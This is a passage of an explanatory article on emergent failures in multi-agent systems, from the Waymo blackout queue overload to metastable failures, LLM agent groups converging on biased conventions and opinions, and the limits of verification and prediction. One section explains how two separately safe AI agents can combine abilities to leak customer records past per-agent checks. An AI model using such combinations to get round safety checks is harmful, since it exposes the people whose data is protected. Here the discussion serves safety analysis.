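# Emergent Failures in Multi-Agent Systems: Prediction, Explanation and the Speed of Intervention

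## What is an emergent failure?

An emergent failure is a failure of a whole system that comes from how its parts interact rather than from any one part failing. Power grids, financial markets and nuclear plants have had such failures, and robotaxi fleets and teams of AI programs can have them too. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 led to a small, well-documented case.

A fire at a substation of the utility PG&E left nearly a third of the city without electricity and many traffic lights dark. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests spiked and a backlog formed, leaving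 cars stopped at junctions. Three days later, Waymo wrote in the blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its fleet had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage.

The times come from a filing to the state regulator, in which Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some signals were dark by noon, yet the fleet had no notable trouble for about five hours. Around 5 p.m. the requests rose well above their usual volume and the answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. In total, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. Not all of these stops happened at dark signals; Waymo attributes some to congestion and other drivers.

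A modest overload can produce long waits. Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, so a small staff can keep up as long as the requests arrive at scattered times. If *a* requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer only *c*, the queue grows by *a* − *c* every minute, and after *t* minutes a new request waits about (*a* − *c*)*t*/*c* minutes. With illustrative values of *c* = 60 and *a* = 66, half an hour of this 10% overload leaves 180 requests in the queue, and the next car waits three minutes in the road.

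No car in that example is defective. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving safety, took a similar view of the real event. He told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and that the company had suffered an "operational management failure". Waymo has an interest in clearing its cars, so it helps that an outsider agrees, but Koopman spoke two days after the outage and without the company's data.

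Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the operator treats each vehicle as independent and not as part of a larger system. Smith also suspected that poor handling of the queue could have made delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would produce. He labelled this speculation, and it is still unconfirmed.

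An *agent* is a program, machine, person or organisation that observes its surroundings and acts on them by its own rule. In the Waymo case, each car, remote worker and human driver at the junction was an agent. A *multi-agent system* is a set of agents whose actions affect one another, here through the streets and the queue for remote help. A *component specification* states what one part must do, under stated assumptions about its surroundings. The car's specification was roughly to stop at the dark signal, go when it was safe, and ask for help and wait if unsure. The assumption that an answer would come promptly was reasonable for one car but false for several hundred on the same evening.

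A *cascade* is a process in which each failure or reaction makes further ones more likely. In San Francisco, every unanswered request lengthened the wait for the requests behind it, and every stationary car obstructed the traffic behind it. A *trigger* is the event that starts a failure, as distinct from whatever keeps it going. The trigger here was the power cut, but it explains little, because some signals had been dark for five hours before the queue overflowed.

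The *point of no return* is the moment after which no available intervention can prevent the system-level failure. According to city records, it came before Waymo decided to suspend service. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. The agency counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, because ending new rides did not move the cars already stopped in intersections. Firefighters had found a Waymo car in their way at the burning substation as early as 2:20 p.m. But the city had logged six incidents the previous Saturday, when there was no emergency, so a dispatcher could have inferred little from one more blocked road about whether a wider failure was coming.

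### Broken parts and common faults

A thought experiment distinguishes an emergent failure from two similar kinds of failure. In it, a single Waymo car drives through the darkened city while the remote staff are free to help. If the car fails because of a broken sensor, a mechanic can fix it. If the whole fleet runs software that cannot recognise a dark signal, the lone car also fails, as would any other car in its place. Hundreds of cars may stop at once, but each stops because of the software, not because of the other cars. In an emergent failure, the lone car gets through. It sends a request to the remote staff, someone answers within seconds, and it drives on. The failure occurs only when many cars do this at once.

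The distinction is less clear in practice. The Waymo cars all followed the same confirmation rule, which was not itself the fault but helped turn one power cut into hundreds of simultaneous requests. The rule was also arguably a design error from the start. Smith has pressed for years for a minimum standard for what an automated car may do while it waits for help, and he doubts that a car should count as highly automated if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. On that view, the cars correctly followed a bad specification. The failure is still emergent, because the flaw showed only when many cars requested help at once.

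### Complexity and coupling

The best-known theory of such events came out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The sociologist Charles Perrow recounts in his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) that four things failed there. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one failure by itself, but together the failures produced instrument readings that were correct yet misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half the core melted.

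Perrow sorted systems along two dimensions. *Interactive complexity* is the potential for parts to interact in unplanned sequences that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand (closely paraphrased from Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*). It is high where parts are close together, share connections, feed back on one another and can be observed only indirectly. Perrow called systems with few such interactions linear. *Tight coupling* means that parts are linked with so little slack that a disturbance in one quickly reaches the others. In a tightly coupled process, the work cannot be delayed, the steps run in one order, and there are few substitutes.

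| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam: engineers can understand what broke, but they cannot isolate it, and other parts go with it | Nuclear plant: small failures combine in ways operators cannot read, and spread quickly |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line: a stoppage in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end | University: decisions collide in surprising ways, but a colleague can replace an absent teacher and a dean can retract a mistake |

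Nuclear plants are in the dangerous corner of Perrow's grid, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow (2012) wrote in *Getting to Catastrophe* that complexity produces a surprising failure, which tight coupling then turns into a cascade. He held that such accidents are inevitable in these systems, and he also used the grid to derive a dilemma about who should have authority in an emergency.

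A system's position on the grid can change. Perrow's example is air traffic control, which became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible. The Waymo fleet seems to have become more tightly coupled in an afternoon, with the same cars and the same rules. On an ordinary day, a car can wait a few seconds for an answer from the remote staff and nobody notices, but that slack depended on the staff having spare time, which ran out. The grid's two dimensions are also not wholly separate, because tight coupling in a design itself leads to interactive complexity, as Dulac and colleagues observe.

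Perrow's category is also narrower than emergent failure. His accidents begin with two or more failures of parts, whereas Dulac and colleagues point out that parts that work perfectly can also interact unsafely. He also reserved the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries very hard to be safe, so he excluded the Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima disasters, which he blamed on management. The term "emergent" describes only how a failure happens, so a failure can be emergent even if a company had every chance to plan for it and is to blame.

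### Groups of AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to AI agents that interact with one another. Two of its seven risk factors bear on emergent failure. One, "network effects", includes cases where a system works as intended locally but contributes to serious harm globally. In a small experiment illustrating this, the language model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and, after each rewrite, answered factual questions from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite lost only around 6% of the surviving answers, which an editor checking a single rewrite might well let pass. A newer model would probably lose less, but small losses still compound along a chain of rewrites.

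Emergent failures also include common faults. If a few underlying models power most agents, those agents share weaknesses and can fail together, no matter how different they look from outside.

"Destabilising dynamics" concerns agents that adapt to one another. For example, Q-learning is a standard method by which a program learns from rewards which action to take. Under modest conditions, a single Q-learner is certain to reach an optimal strategy, but several learners whose goals partly conflict may keep adapting to one another in cycles and never settle. Hammond and colleagues also include feedback loops, in which agents' outputs return as their inputs, and phase transitions, in which a small change, such as the arrival of a few new agents, shifts the whole group into different behaviour. Competition favours agents that act faster than their human overseers, which makes all of these dynamics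 harder to manage. The researchers' evidence came mostly from theory and small, abstract games, and they knew of no case of chaotic dynamics in the leading AI systems of early 2025.

### Foreseeing, explaining and stopping

Three questions about any emergent failure are easy to confuse: whether people can foresee it, whether they can explain it afterwards, and whether they can stop it in time. In the San Francisco case, each question had a different answer.

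Predicting a kind of event, or how often it will happen, is different from predicting a particular event. Nobody forecast that Waymo's queue would overflow at five o'clock on 20 December, but several people had forecast that kind of failure. Smith and his fellow law professor Matthew Wansley had already called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed remote assistants and for driverless cars obstructing the road. After the event, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, said "This is not an edge case", arguing that California loses power all the time (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). The earlier call for planning is better evidence that this kind of failure was predictable, because Cummings spoke with hindsight.

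The explanation emerged gradually. In the first days, experts cited by Axios suspected that the blackout had cut the cellular link between the cars and the remote staff. Waymo's blog post instead blamed the backlog. A Waymo representative largely repeated that account at a regulatory conference on 9 January, but the company withheld the number of stalled cars and the timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it released the number of stops and the main times. At a city hearing in March it still declined to tell supervisors how long the cars had obstructed traffic, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. SFCTA's summary mistakenly refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, when that figure counts stops. The mechanism is now fairly well understood, but its share of the damage is still unclear, and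 SFMTA concedes that it can be difficult to separate the harm the cars did from the harm the outage did.

People may be able to stop a failure without predicting or explaining it. Dulac and colleagues remark that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing everything that might sink the ship. But stopping a failure does take time, and someone has to answer calls for help. During power outages in San Francisco, city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders between roughly 3 and 8 p.m. and spent most of that time on hold, in one case for much of a 53-minute call. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive about a car in the path of a fire engine. According to texts published in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), she told him at 8:24 p.m. that all the locations were clear, though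 she wrote that her teams had cleared them before seven.

Waymo has since added two remedies for blackouts: an internal alert for sudden jumps in requests about dead signals, and a way to mark a blacked-out region so that cars there send fewer requests. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks, and Waymo cars were again part of the gridlock (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Lurie wrote to the state asking for stricter rules and cited reports that the manual overrides meant for public-safety crews had not worked as designed.

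## Why can parts that each meet their specification fail together?

A component's specification describes how it will behave under certain conditions. In the San Francisco blackout, the condition was that Waymo's remote staff answer promptly, and they did not. An engineer who tests a part alone supplies the right conditions herself, so the test cannot show what happens when other parts remove them. Abilities that are harmless separately can also cause harm in combination, and parts can create situations for one another that nobody tested.

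### Harmless abilities that combine

Suppose one AI agent in a company can read customer records but cannot send anything outside, and another can email anyone but cannot read the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but together they can if they exchange messages. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) reduced such cases to their smallest form, which has two abilities, *u*₁ and *u*₂, and a forbidden result, *f*. Anyone with both abilities can reach *f*, but agent A has only *u*₁ and agent B has only *u*₂.

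The *closure* of a set of abilities is everything the set leads to. We compute it by starting with the set, adding the results of every rule whose ingredients are all present, and repeating until nothing new appears. The closure of {*u*₁} is just {*u*₁}, because the rule also needs *u*₂. Likewise, the closure of {*u*₂} is just {*u*₂}. But {*u*₁, *u*₂} has both ingredients, so its closure is {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}. Safety in this sense is *non-compositional*, meaning that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe, as when two agents that each pass a check for *f* fail it as a pair.

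A program can do this computation quickly. For each rule, it keeps a count of the ingredients still missing and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. With *n* abilities and *m* rules of at most *k* ingredients each, the work grows in proportion to *n* + *mk*. In Spera's example of a travel assistant, the program starts with two abilities, understanding the request and looking up the customer's profile. After five rounds, it has derived all twelve, including booking a flight, which requires both a price and a visa check.

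The failure requires a rule that combines two or more abilities. A diagram hides such rules if every arrow runs from one single ability to another. It then implies that two agents together can reach nothing that at least one of them couldn't reach alone, so checking the agents separately would be enough. Spera found rules that combine abilities in 42.6% of 900 runs from ToolBench and TaskBench, two public benchmarks in which language models use several software tools. These were ordinary dependencies, like the price and the visa check, rather than safety incidents, so the figure shows that the structure is common but not how often it leads to anything forbidden. The figure also depends on an automatic labelling rule that annotators checked on a tenth of the runs, and a planned repetition on two other benchmarks was still pending.

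Spera concedes that the mathematical fact is old. Logicians knew it from rules of the form "if *p* and *q*, then *r*", and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine small privileges into large ones. Spera claims that a formal version is useful for AI agents. However, one of the paper's theorems looks wrong. It states that deciding whether a given set of abilities is a *minimal* unsafe set (unsafe, but safe if any one ability is removed) is coNP-complete, which would make the problem intractable in general. But the paper's own closure method can be used to decide this quickly, by computing the closure of the set and then computing it again with each ability left out in turn. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets, by contrast, can take very long because there may be exponentially many.

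A company that knows the rules can therefore pool its agents' abilities and run the check before connecting them. But the rules are hard to know, and if nobody has thought of a dangerous combination, the closure will not contain its result and the check will pass.

### Feedback that outlasts its cause

A *metastable failure* is a failed state that persists after its trigger has gone because of feedback among the parts, called a *sustaining loop*. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named the pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* and described such failures as much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. The standard example involves retries.

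Suppose a database can answer 300 queries a second. An application sends 280 a second, waits one second for each answer, and resends the query once if none comes. The database still processes queries that have timed out. Normally, every answer arrives in time, so there are no retries. Then the database freezes for ten seconds. By the end of the freeze, 2,800 queries and about 2,500 retries are waiting, which is more than 17 seconds of work. Every new query joins the back of this queue, times out and is retried, so 560 queries now arrive each second and the queue grows by 260 a second. The database is running at full speed again, but nearly all of its answers come too late to be useful.

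At 140 queries a second, the system would have recovered from the same freeze. Even if the application sends every query twice, only 280 arrive each second and the database can answer 300, so the queue shrinks and answers arrive in time again after about two minutes. If the load is *a* and the capacity is *c*, retries can sustain the overload when 2*a* > *c*, which here means any load above 150. Between 150 and 300, the system works well until something disturbs it. Once it has failed, an operator has to switch off the retries or cut the load below 150, even though the system handled a load of 280 without trouble before the freeze.

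Both parts still meet their specifications. The database answers 300 queries a second, as specified, and the application retries as its programmers intended. The freeze triggered the failure, but fixing the cause of the freeze would not end the failure.

Operators often choose to run in this vulnerable range because it is efficient. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second, behind a cache that answers 90% of requests. Together they can serve 3,000 requests a second, but if the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database.

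Huang and colleagues also read hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. These included at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers resorted to turning away load in over 55% of them. About 45% of the triggers involved hidden bugs or engineers' errors, such as faulty configuration changes. The longest outage, at IBM, lasted just over three days. Companies mostly publish reports on severe outages, and the researchers had to judge from patchy descriptions which ones were metastable failures, so the survey shows that many organisations have had such failures but not how often they occur.

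Brooker (2021) welcomed the attention to the problem but thought Bronson and colleagues had overstated how new it was, since people in control engineering, operations research and health care already knew such failures well.

These accounts mostly describe metastable failure as overload that sustains itself. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause in the design. They give each component a *potential*, a number that is zero when the component is in a good state and positive otherwise. The component's own actions never raise its potential. For a server, the potential could be the number of waiting requests beyond what it can serve in one step. For a client sending those requests, it could be the number of unanswered requests beyond a normal backlog. A component is *stabilising* if its potential falls to zero and stays there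 as long as its surroundings behave well.

A *metastable fault* is a cycle of stabilising components in which each has an action that can raise the next one's potential or keep it from falling. In the retry case, the client's retries lengthen the server's queue. The server then spends time on retries of requests it has already answered, so the client's backlog does not shrink. In the researchers' simulation, the server could handle 35 requests per time step, with 30 new ones arriving and a retry every four steps. The system recovered from a mild surge in demand, but after a worse one the backlog kept growing even though demand had returned to 30.

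Under the paper's assumptions, a metastable failure cannot occur without such a cycle, but a system with a cycle may still recover if it does its work in the right order. For example, if a server handles new requests before retries, the client receives useful answers and the retries eventually stop. Farahbakhsh and colleagues consider this a better remedy than turning customers away.

Their account also covers failures that do not look like a growing queue. At a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, a manager program was supposed to keep a minimum number of servers active. If a server failed to send its regular "heartbeat" message, the manager treated it as crashed, put it to sleep and woke another. When several servers did crash, the remaining ones were overloaded and began to miss heartbeats, so the manager put them to sleep too. Servers went to sleep at once but woke slowly,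 so the replacements were overloaded as well and missed heartbeats in turn. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered.

### Unbiased agents in biased groups

Groups of language-model agents can also settle into a state that tests on a single agent would not suggest. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; *Science Advances*, 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent's prompt contains its last five encounters and does not mention a group. With ten letters to choose from, the groups agreed on a single letter, and did so within 15 rounds for every model except the oldest.

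The researchers also tested agents with only two letters to choose from, Q and M. They first tested agents with an empty memory and found no statistically significant preference for either letter in any of the four models. They then ran 40 groups of each model.

| Model | Single agents with empty memory choosing M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
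| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

Claude's result is weak evidence, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve. Chance cannot plausibly explain the other three results.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how the bias arises in Llama 3.1. An agent almost always repeats its letter after a success and switches after a failure. This pattern is the same for Q and M, and the second choice is still balanced. The bias appears at the third choice. An agent that played M and then Q, failing both times, picks M next in 84.8% of cases, while an agent that played Q and then M, also failing both times, picks Q in only 45.1%. Averaged over the most likely memories, the share choosing M is 56.3%. Agents then encounter M more often, succeed with it more often and repeat it, until the whole group uses it.

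So the agents were unbiased only in that they had no preference before they played. The model's reactions to certain memories were biased from the start, but an agent acquires those memories only by playing with others. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, confirmed this by recording a model's choice probabilities for every possible memory and then simulating whole groups from them. They used eleven pairs of words and four models. Some groups amplified the preference of individual agents, some reversed it, and some developed a preference where individuals had none. Single Llama agents, for example, leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Above a certain size, groups with the same model and pair of words always settled on the same word if they reached agreement. That size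 ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the rules of the game in the original study made agreement trivial, and that the models might have recognised the game from their training data and acted out its known ending. When they showed a model the prompt, it identified a coordination game and predicted quick agreement. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models took it for a two-player game. If agents had stuck with their first success, as the models recommended, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed.

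The objection is even weaker for the collective bias, which differs between models. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that start in full agreement on Q switch to M without outside pressure. A bias also appeared when the researchers replaced the letters with random six-character strings, which the training data are unlikely to have favoured. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that an influence of prior knowledge is difficult to rule out conclusively. But the source of the bias matters little to anyone who relies on tests of single agents, because those tests did not detect it.

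Letters are harmless, but De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found a related effect with political and social opinions. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing views. One agent at a time sees what all the others support and chooses a side, with no memory of earlier rounds. Let *m* be the lead of the first opinion, from −1 (everyone supports the second) to 1 (everyone supports the first). The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is then close to

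½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1},

where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their own leaning.

Physicists use the same formula for magnets, and it implies that a group can get stuck on either side if β is large enough and *h* is small enough. For example, if β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, an agent that sees an even split chooses the first opinion 69% of the time. But if most agents in a large group start with the second opinion, about 94% of the group can continue to hold it for a long time.

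In the experiments, groups of 50 agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B always moved from an even split towards "gender self-identification" and away from "biological sex classification". But when 90% of the agents started with "biological sex classification", nearly every group kept it. Gemma groups could get stuck in this way on over 60% of the opinion pairs, and ChatGPT groups on about 30%. Between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", however, Gemma groups settled on renewable energy from every starting point.

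A temporary disturbance can also have a permanent effect, as in the retry example. The researchers added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after those agents left. The paper's abstract refers to small numbers of adversarial agents, but 35 is not a small number relative to 50. In this paper, "misaligned" means only that a group holds the opposite of the opinion it would choose from an even start, which is not necessarily harmful.

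### Contracts between parts

An *assume-guarantee contract* states what a part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. To prove that a whole system has a given property, an engineer first shows that each part meets its contract. She then shows that each assumption follows from the other parts' guarantees or from known facts about the environment, and that all the guarantees together imply the property.

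In the leaked-records example, the property is that no customer record leaves the company. The first agent guarantees that its messages never contain a record. The second assumes that it receives no records, and guarantees that it emails only what it has received. The first agent's guarantee satisfies the second's assumption, so the property holds for the pair. The engineer has to name the property in advance, whereas Spera's closure computation finds everything that a growing set of abilities can reach, provided the rules are complete.

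The retry example is harder because its contracts are circular. The database guarantees an answer within a second, assuming that at most 300 queries arrive each second. The application guarantees to send at most 280 queries each second, assuming that answers come within a second. Each guarantee satisfies the other's assumption, so if the system starts in a good state, neither part will be the first to violate its contract. But after the ten-second freeze both assumptions are false, so neither contract requires anything of its part. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call this a bootstrap problem, in which each component needs the others to behave well before it can recover.

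A better contract removes the circular dependence. If the application guarantees at most 280 new queries and 10 retries a second, whether or not answers arrive, the database never receives more than 290 queries a second. Its queue then shrinks after a freeze of any length, and the system recovers without help.

A contract could also exclude the collective bias in the naming game, but it would need a much broader guarantee than the one the researchers tested. The agent would have to treat the two letters alike after every possible memory. With two letters, each remembered encounter has four possible outcomes, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 different memories of five encounters. With ten letters, there are 100⁵, or ten billion, different memories.

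Contracts are attractive because checking a system as a whole becomes much harder as agents are added. If each agent has 100 possible states, ten agents have 10²⁰ joint states. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the known limits. For one agent, standard methods run in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model. For several agents running side by side, the same kind of check is PSPACE-complete in the size of the parts, and every known method can take exponential time. Determining what a group of agents could bring about by acting together is harder still. If the agents remember everything but cannot see one another's internal states, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Dantas and colleagues consider this the realistic case for language-model agents.

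With contracts, an engineer can check the agents one at a time and then compare assumptions with guarantees. For language-model agents, this is still mostly a proposal. Dantas and colleagues list contracts between agents as an open research direction. Of the 38 studies they reviewed, two verified multi-agent systems, and both merged the agents into a single model. Writing the contracts is also difficult. On one benchmark, language models translated plain-language planning tasks into a formal language. Of the translations, 96.1% were grammatically correct, but only 24.8% to 34.2% meant the same as the original. The reviewers rate their confidence in these last figures as very low because they come from a single benchmark.

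Even a correct proof covers only the assumptions someone wrote down. Farahbakhsh and colleagues recount a case in which an air-conditioning failure caused a computer to overheat. A temperature-control program put the machine to sleep. The program that distributes work then wrongly treated it as idle and gave it more work, which kept it hot. Designers would surely include load in a contract between the work distributor and the machine, but few would think to include temperature. At the gaming platform, the unwritten assumptions were that a busy server still sends its heartbeats and that waking a server takes no longer than putting one to sleep.

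Farahbakhsh and colleagues try to reduce the number of assumptions by proving recovery from a whole class of disturbances. Their redesigned cluster manager delays each sleep command by more than the time a server takes to wake plus one heartbeat timeout. They proved that it restores the minimum number of active servers after any temporary series of crashes, and they did not need to know why the overloaded servers had missed their heartbeats to design it. But the proof assumes that overload ends as soon as enough servers are awake, so it would not apply to servers that need several minutes to clear a backlog and could keep missing heartbeats during that time.

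## Is predicting such failures possible in principle?

Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved, without simulating every possible series of crashes, that their cluster manager recovers. Some researchers argue that many systems allow no such shortcut. Others have shown that no algorithm can compute certain large-scale properties of a system from the rules that its parts follow. Forecasters also have to work with imperfect measurements, whose errors may grow, and with people who change their plans because of a forecast. Each of these obstacles is real, but each rules out less than people often conclude.

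### Systems without shortcuts

A *cellular automaton* is a grid of cells that update together in steps. Every cell follows the same rule, which depends only on nearby cells. The best-known example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. The R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, grows irregularly under this rule and sends off small travelling patterns called gliders. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run the game, which shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

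Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls the large-scale state in such cases *weakly emergent*, meaning that one can derive it from the rule of the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulation. Even a being with unlimited computing speed would have to go through the steps. The definition requires that no shorter derivation exists, which is much harder to show than that nobody has found one. Ryan (2006), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, objects that weak emergence is a limitation of the observer rather than a property of the system, because the large-scale state is already implicit in the detailed one. The disagreement matters little to a forecaster, since a simulation can reveal the outcome on either view.

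Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, gave a reason why there might be no shortcut to predicting some systems. A predictor can get ahead of a system only if its computations are more sophisticated than the system's own. But some systems are *universal computers*, meaning that with the right starting state they can carry out any computation. In the Game of Life, suitably arranged gliders can work as the logic gates of a computer. No predictor is more sophisticated than a universal computer, so no general method can predict what one will do without working through its steps. Wolfram called this *computational irreducibility* and suggested that it is common in nature. This is still a conjecture, and he conceded that the known ways of building universal computers out of physical systems were "arcane".

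Irreducibility also leaves more room for prediction than the word implies. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) examines several precise definitions of irreducibility and finds that each excludes prediction only for all cases at once, over infinite time or with infinite precision. One example is a program that counts bacteria by doubling the number in each generation. If no better method existed, a second program that did the same doubling with some wasted operations would be equally irreducible by the usual measure, which depends only on how the work grows with the number of generations. But the first program would finish sooner and so predict the second program's result.

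Some physical systems can be simulated much faster than they run. A laptop can simulate an hour of cars queuing for remote help in a fraction of a second, so a forecaster who knows the rules and the starting state can simulate every step and does not need a shortcut. This advantage shrinks when the parts of the system are large programs. A faithful simulation of a team of language-model agents has to run the language models, so it takes about as long as the team does on the same hardware. To finish before the team, the forecaster needs faster hardware or an earlier start.

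Repeated simulation can also show how often an outcome occurs. Bedau considers whether a random starting pattern in the Game of Life will soon produce a glider, say within 100 steps, that survives for at least twelve steps. In general, nobody can tell without running the pattern. But after running many random patterns, one can use the share that produced such a glider to estimate the probability that a new random pattern will.

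### Properties that no algorithm can compute

A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm can solve every case of it, even with unlimited time. The classic example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. *More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) proved that many large-scale properties of a simple physical model are undecidable too.

Their model is the Ising lattice, a standard description of a magnet. It is a square grid of *spins*, each in state 0 or 1 and each interacting only with its four neighbours. The energy of an arrangement is

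*H* = Σ *c*ₓᵧ*s*ₓ*s*ᵧ + Σ *M*ₓ*s*ₓ,

where *s*ₓ is the state of the spin at position *x*, *c*ₓᵧ is the strength of the interaction between neighbours *x* and *y*, and *M*ₓ is the external magnetic field at *x*. The arrangement with the lowest energy is the *ground state*. Gu and colleagues asked whether someone who knows every *c* and *M* can compute the magnetisation of the ground state, which is the share of spins in state 1.

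They first designed small blocks of spins that behave like logic gates. When a block is in its lowest-energy arrangement, the spins along one edge represent the inputs and the spins along the opposite edge represent the output. They tiled the lattice with these blocks so that each layer computes the next step of a one-dimensional cellular automaton from the layer before. A magnetic field along the first row sets the starting pattern. If the automaton is a universal computer, the ground state contains the complete history of a computation.

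That history might barely affect the magnetisation, so Gu and colleagues added "magnifier" blocks, large areas whose spins are all 0 or all 1, depending on the state of one cell of the automaton. Large enough magnifiers dominate the lattice, so its magnetisation gives the share of the automaton's cells that are alive, averaged over all time. In some universal automata, that share depends on the result of the computation. An algorithm that could always compute the magnetisation would therefore solve problems that no algorithm can solve. The same method works for other properties, including how strongly distant spins are correlated.

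The proof needs an infinite lattice, because a computation that may never stop needs unlimited room. A finite lattice of *n* by *n* spins has 2 to the power *n*² arrangements, and a computer could in principle calculate the energy of each and pick the lowest. In *Undecidability in Physics*, Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues (2024) state that every undecidable problem must have an infinity hidden in it, since one can solve any finite problem by checking every case. They add that undecidability is a feature of the mathematical model. A physicist who measured a real magnet would still get a definite value.

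Gu and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that physicists understand real materials through concepts, such as phase transitions, that strictly apply only to infinite systems. The later review, which Gu co-wrote, also argues that undecidability in the infinite limit can appear in finite systems as surprising but computable behaviour. This is a good defence of the result's importance for physics, but it does not make the fate of any finite system undecidable, and a fleet of 3,000 cars and a cluster with a fixed amount of memory are both finite.

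Some finite problems are still too large to solve in practice. Wolfram notes that one can always determine the fate of a pattern in a finite automaton, because the automaton must eventually repeat a state. But 100 cells with two states each have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ joint states, and running through them all at a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years. If the automaton can act as a universal computer, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as is checking several agents that run side by side, so a fast general method probably does not exist. This applies to the hardest cases, and many others are easy.

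Random noise weakens the argument further. *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (Braverman, Grigo and Rojas, 2012) studies systems whose state is a point in a bounded region and moves by a fixed rule. For some simple rules, no algorithm can compute even the long-run statistics, such as how often the state falls in a given part of the region. The paper proves that adding a small random displacement after each step makes these statistics computable, for almost every size of displacement. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019) extends the result to systems with infinitely many dimensions. The intuition is that noise blurs nearby states together, which limits how much information the system can store for a computation. Long-run frequencies therefore become easier to predict, even though noise makes the next state harder to predict.

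### Small errors that grow

A forecaster who knows the rules perfectly still has to measure the starting state, and no measurement is exact. In a *chaotic* system, two nearly identical starting states move apart exponentially. If the initial error is δ₀, the error after time *t* is roughly

δ(*t*) = δ₀e^(Λ*t*),

where Λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. The forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest one the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Setting δ₀e^(Λ*t*) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the *forecast horizon*:

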